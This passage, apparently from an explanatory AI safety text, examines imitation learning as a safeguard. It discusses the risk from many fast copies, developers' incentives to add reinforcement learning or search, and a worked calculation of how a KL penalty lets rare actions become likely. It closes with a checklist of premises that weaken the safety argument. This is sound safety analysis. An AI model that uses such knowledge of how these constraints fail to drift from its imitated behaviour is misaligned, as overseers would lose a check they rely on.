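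Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing about a single imitator in a familiar situation, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about speed and copying. No training text shows what a person does when a million fast copies of that person exist, so it is unclear what an accurate imitation would do. Even if each copy acted as an ordinary person would, their total effect could be unlike anything one person could cause. Cohen and Hutter also defend a narrower claim, that imitators probably wouldn't cause human extinction. An imitator could meet that standard and still help a criminal, as some people would.

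### What developers give up

The ceiling also makes a student less useful. For that reason, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) predicts that other methods will outcompete imitation in the long run, though imitators might first be useful as research assistants.

This gives developers a reason to weaken the safeguard. Once a student matches its oracle, a company can often improve the student by adding search or reinforcement learning, and a company that refuses may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Imitation also requires good examples. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers who run out of them could continue by training each system on its own experience, which would remove the fixed oracle.

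A common compromise is to apply reinforcement learning but penalise the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If the imitator would take some action with probability q, making that action certain costs β log(1/q). For an action with a probability of one in 1,000, the cost is 6.9β. For one in a million, it is 13.8β. The second action is a thousand times as rare, but the penalty is only twice as large, so a moderately higher reward could be enough to make the model do something its human examples almost never did.

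*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty of this kind can fail to prevent undesired behaviour when the starting model is a predictor. If so, a developer who starts with a safe imitator and adds some reinforcement learning cannot assume that the result is nearly as safe.

### Questions about a training run

The argument applies to a whole training run and what people later do with the model, so a developer who wants to rely on it could start with the questions below.

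| Premise | Question | Answer that weakens the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the oracle do the task from the same information as the student? | No, the labels are measurements or use hindsight |
| 1 | Does the oracle stay the same throughout training? | No, each new student helps to produce a stronger one |
| 2 | Does the student earn the best score by matching the oracle? | No, a verifier can reward better answers |
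| 2 | Does the oracle act on its own best judgement, with few random errors? | No, or the labels come from many varied experts |
| 2 | Will anyone add search, or make many attempts and check them? | Yes, or the weights will be public |
| 3 | Did the student start with random weights? | No, it had already learned from a large amount of text |
| 3 | Is there only one task, with the same rules in every example? | No, the student has to work out the rules from its input |
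| 3 | Are the possible outputs useless outside the task? | No, the student can write text or code |
| 4 | Have people studied the oracle closely, beyond its accuracy on this task? | No, they know it mainly from a few tests |
| 4 | Is the oracle free of tendencies that its answers could pass on? | Unknown, especially if it is a language model with the same base as the student |
| 4 | Do people know what the oracle's abilities would lead to if they were cheap and widely available? | No, only a few users have had access, at a high price |
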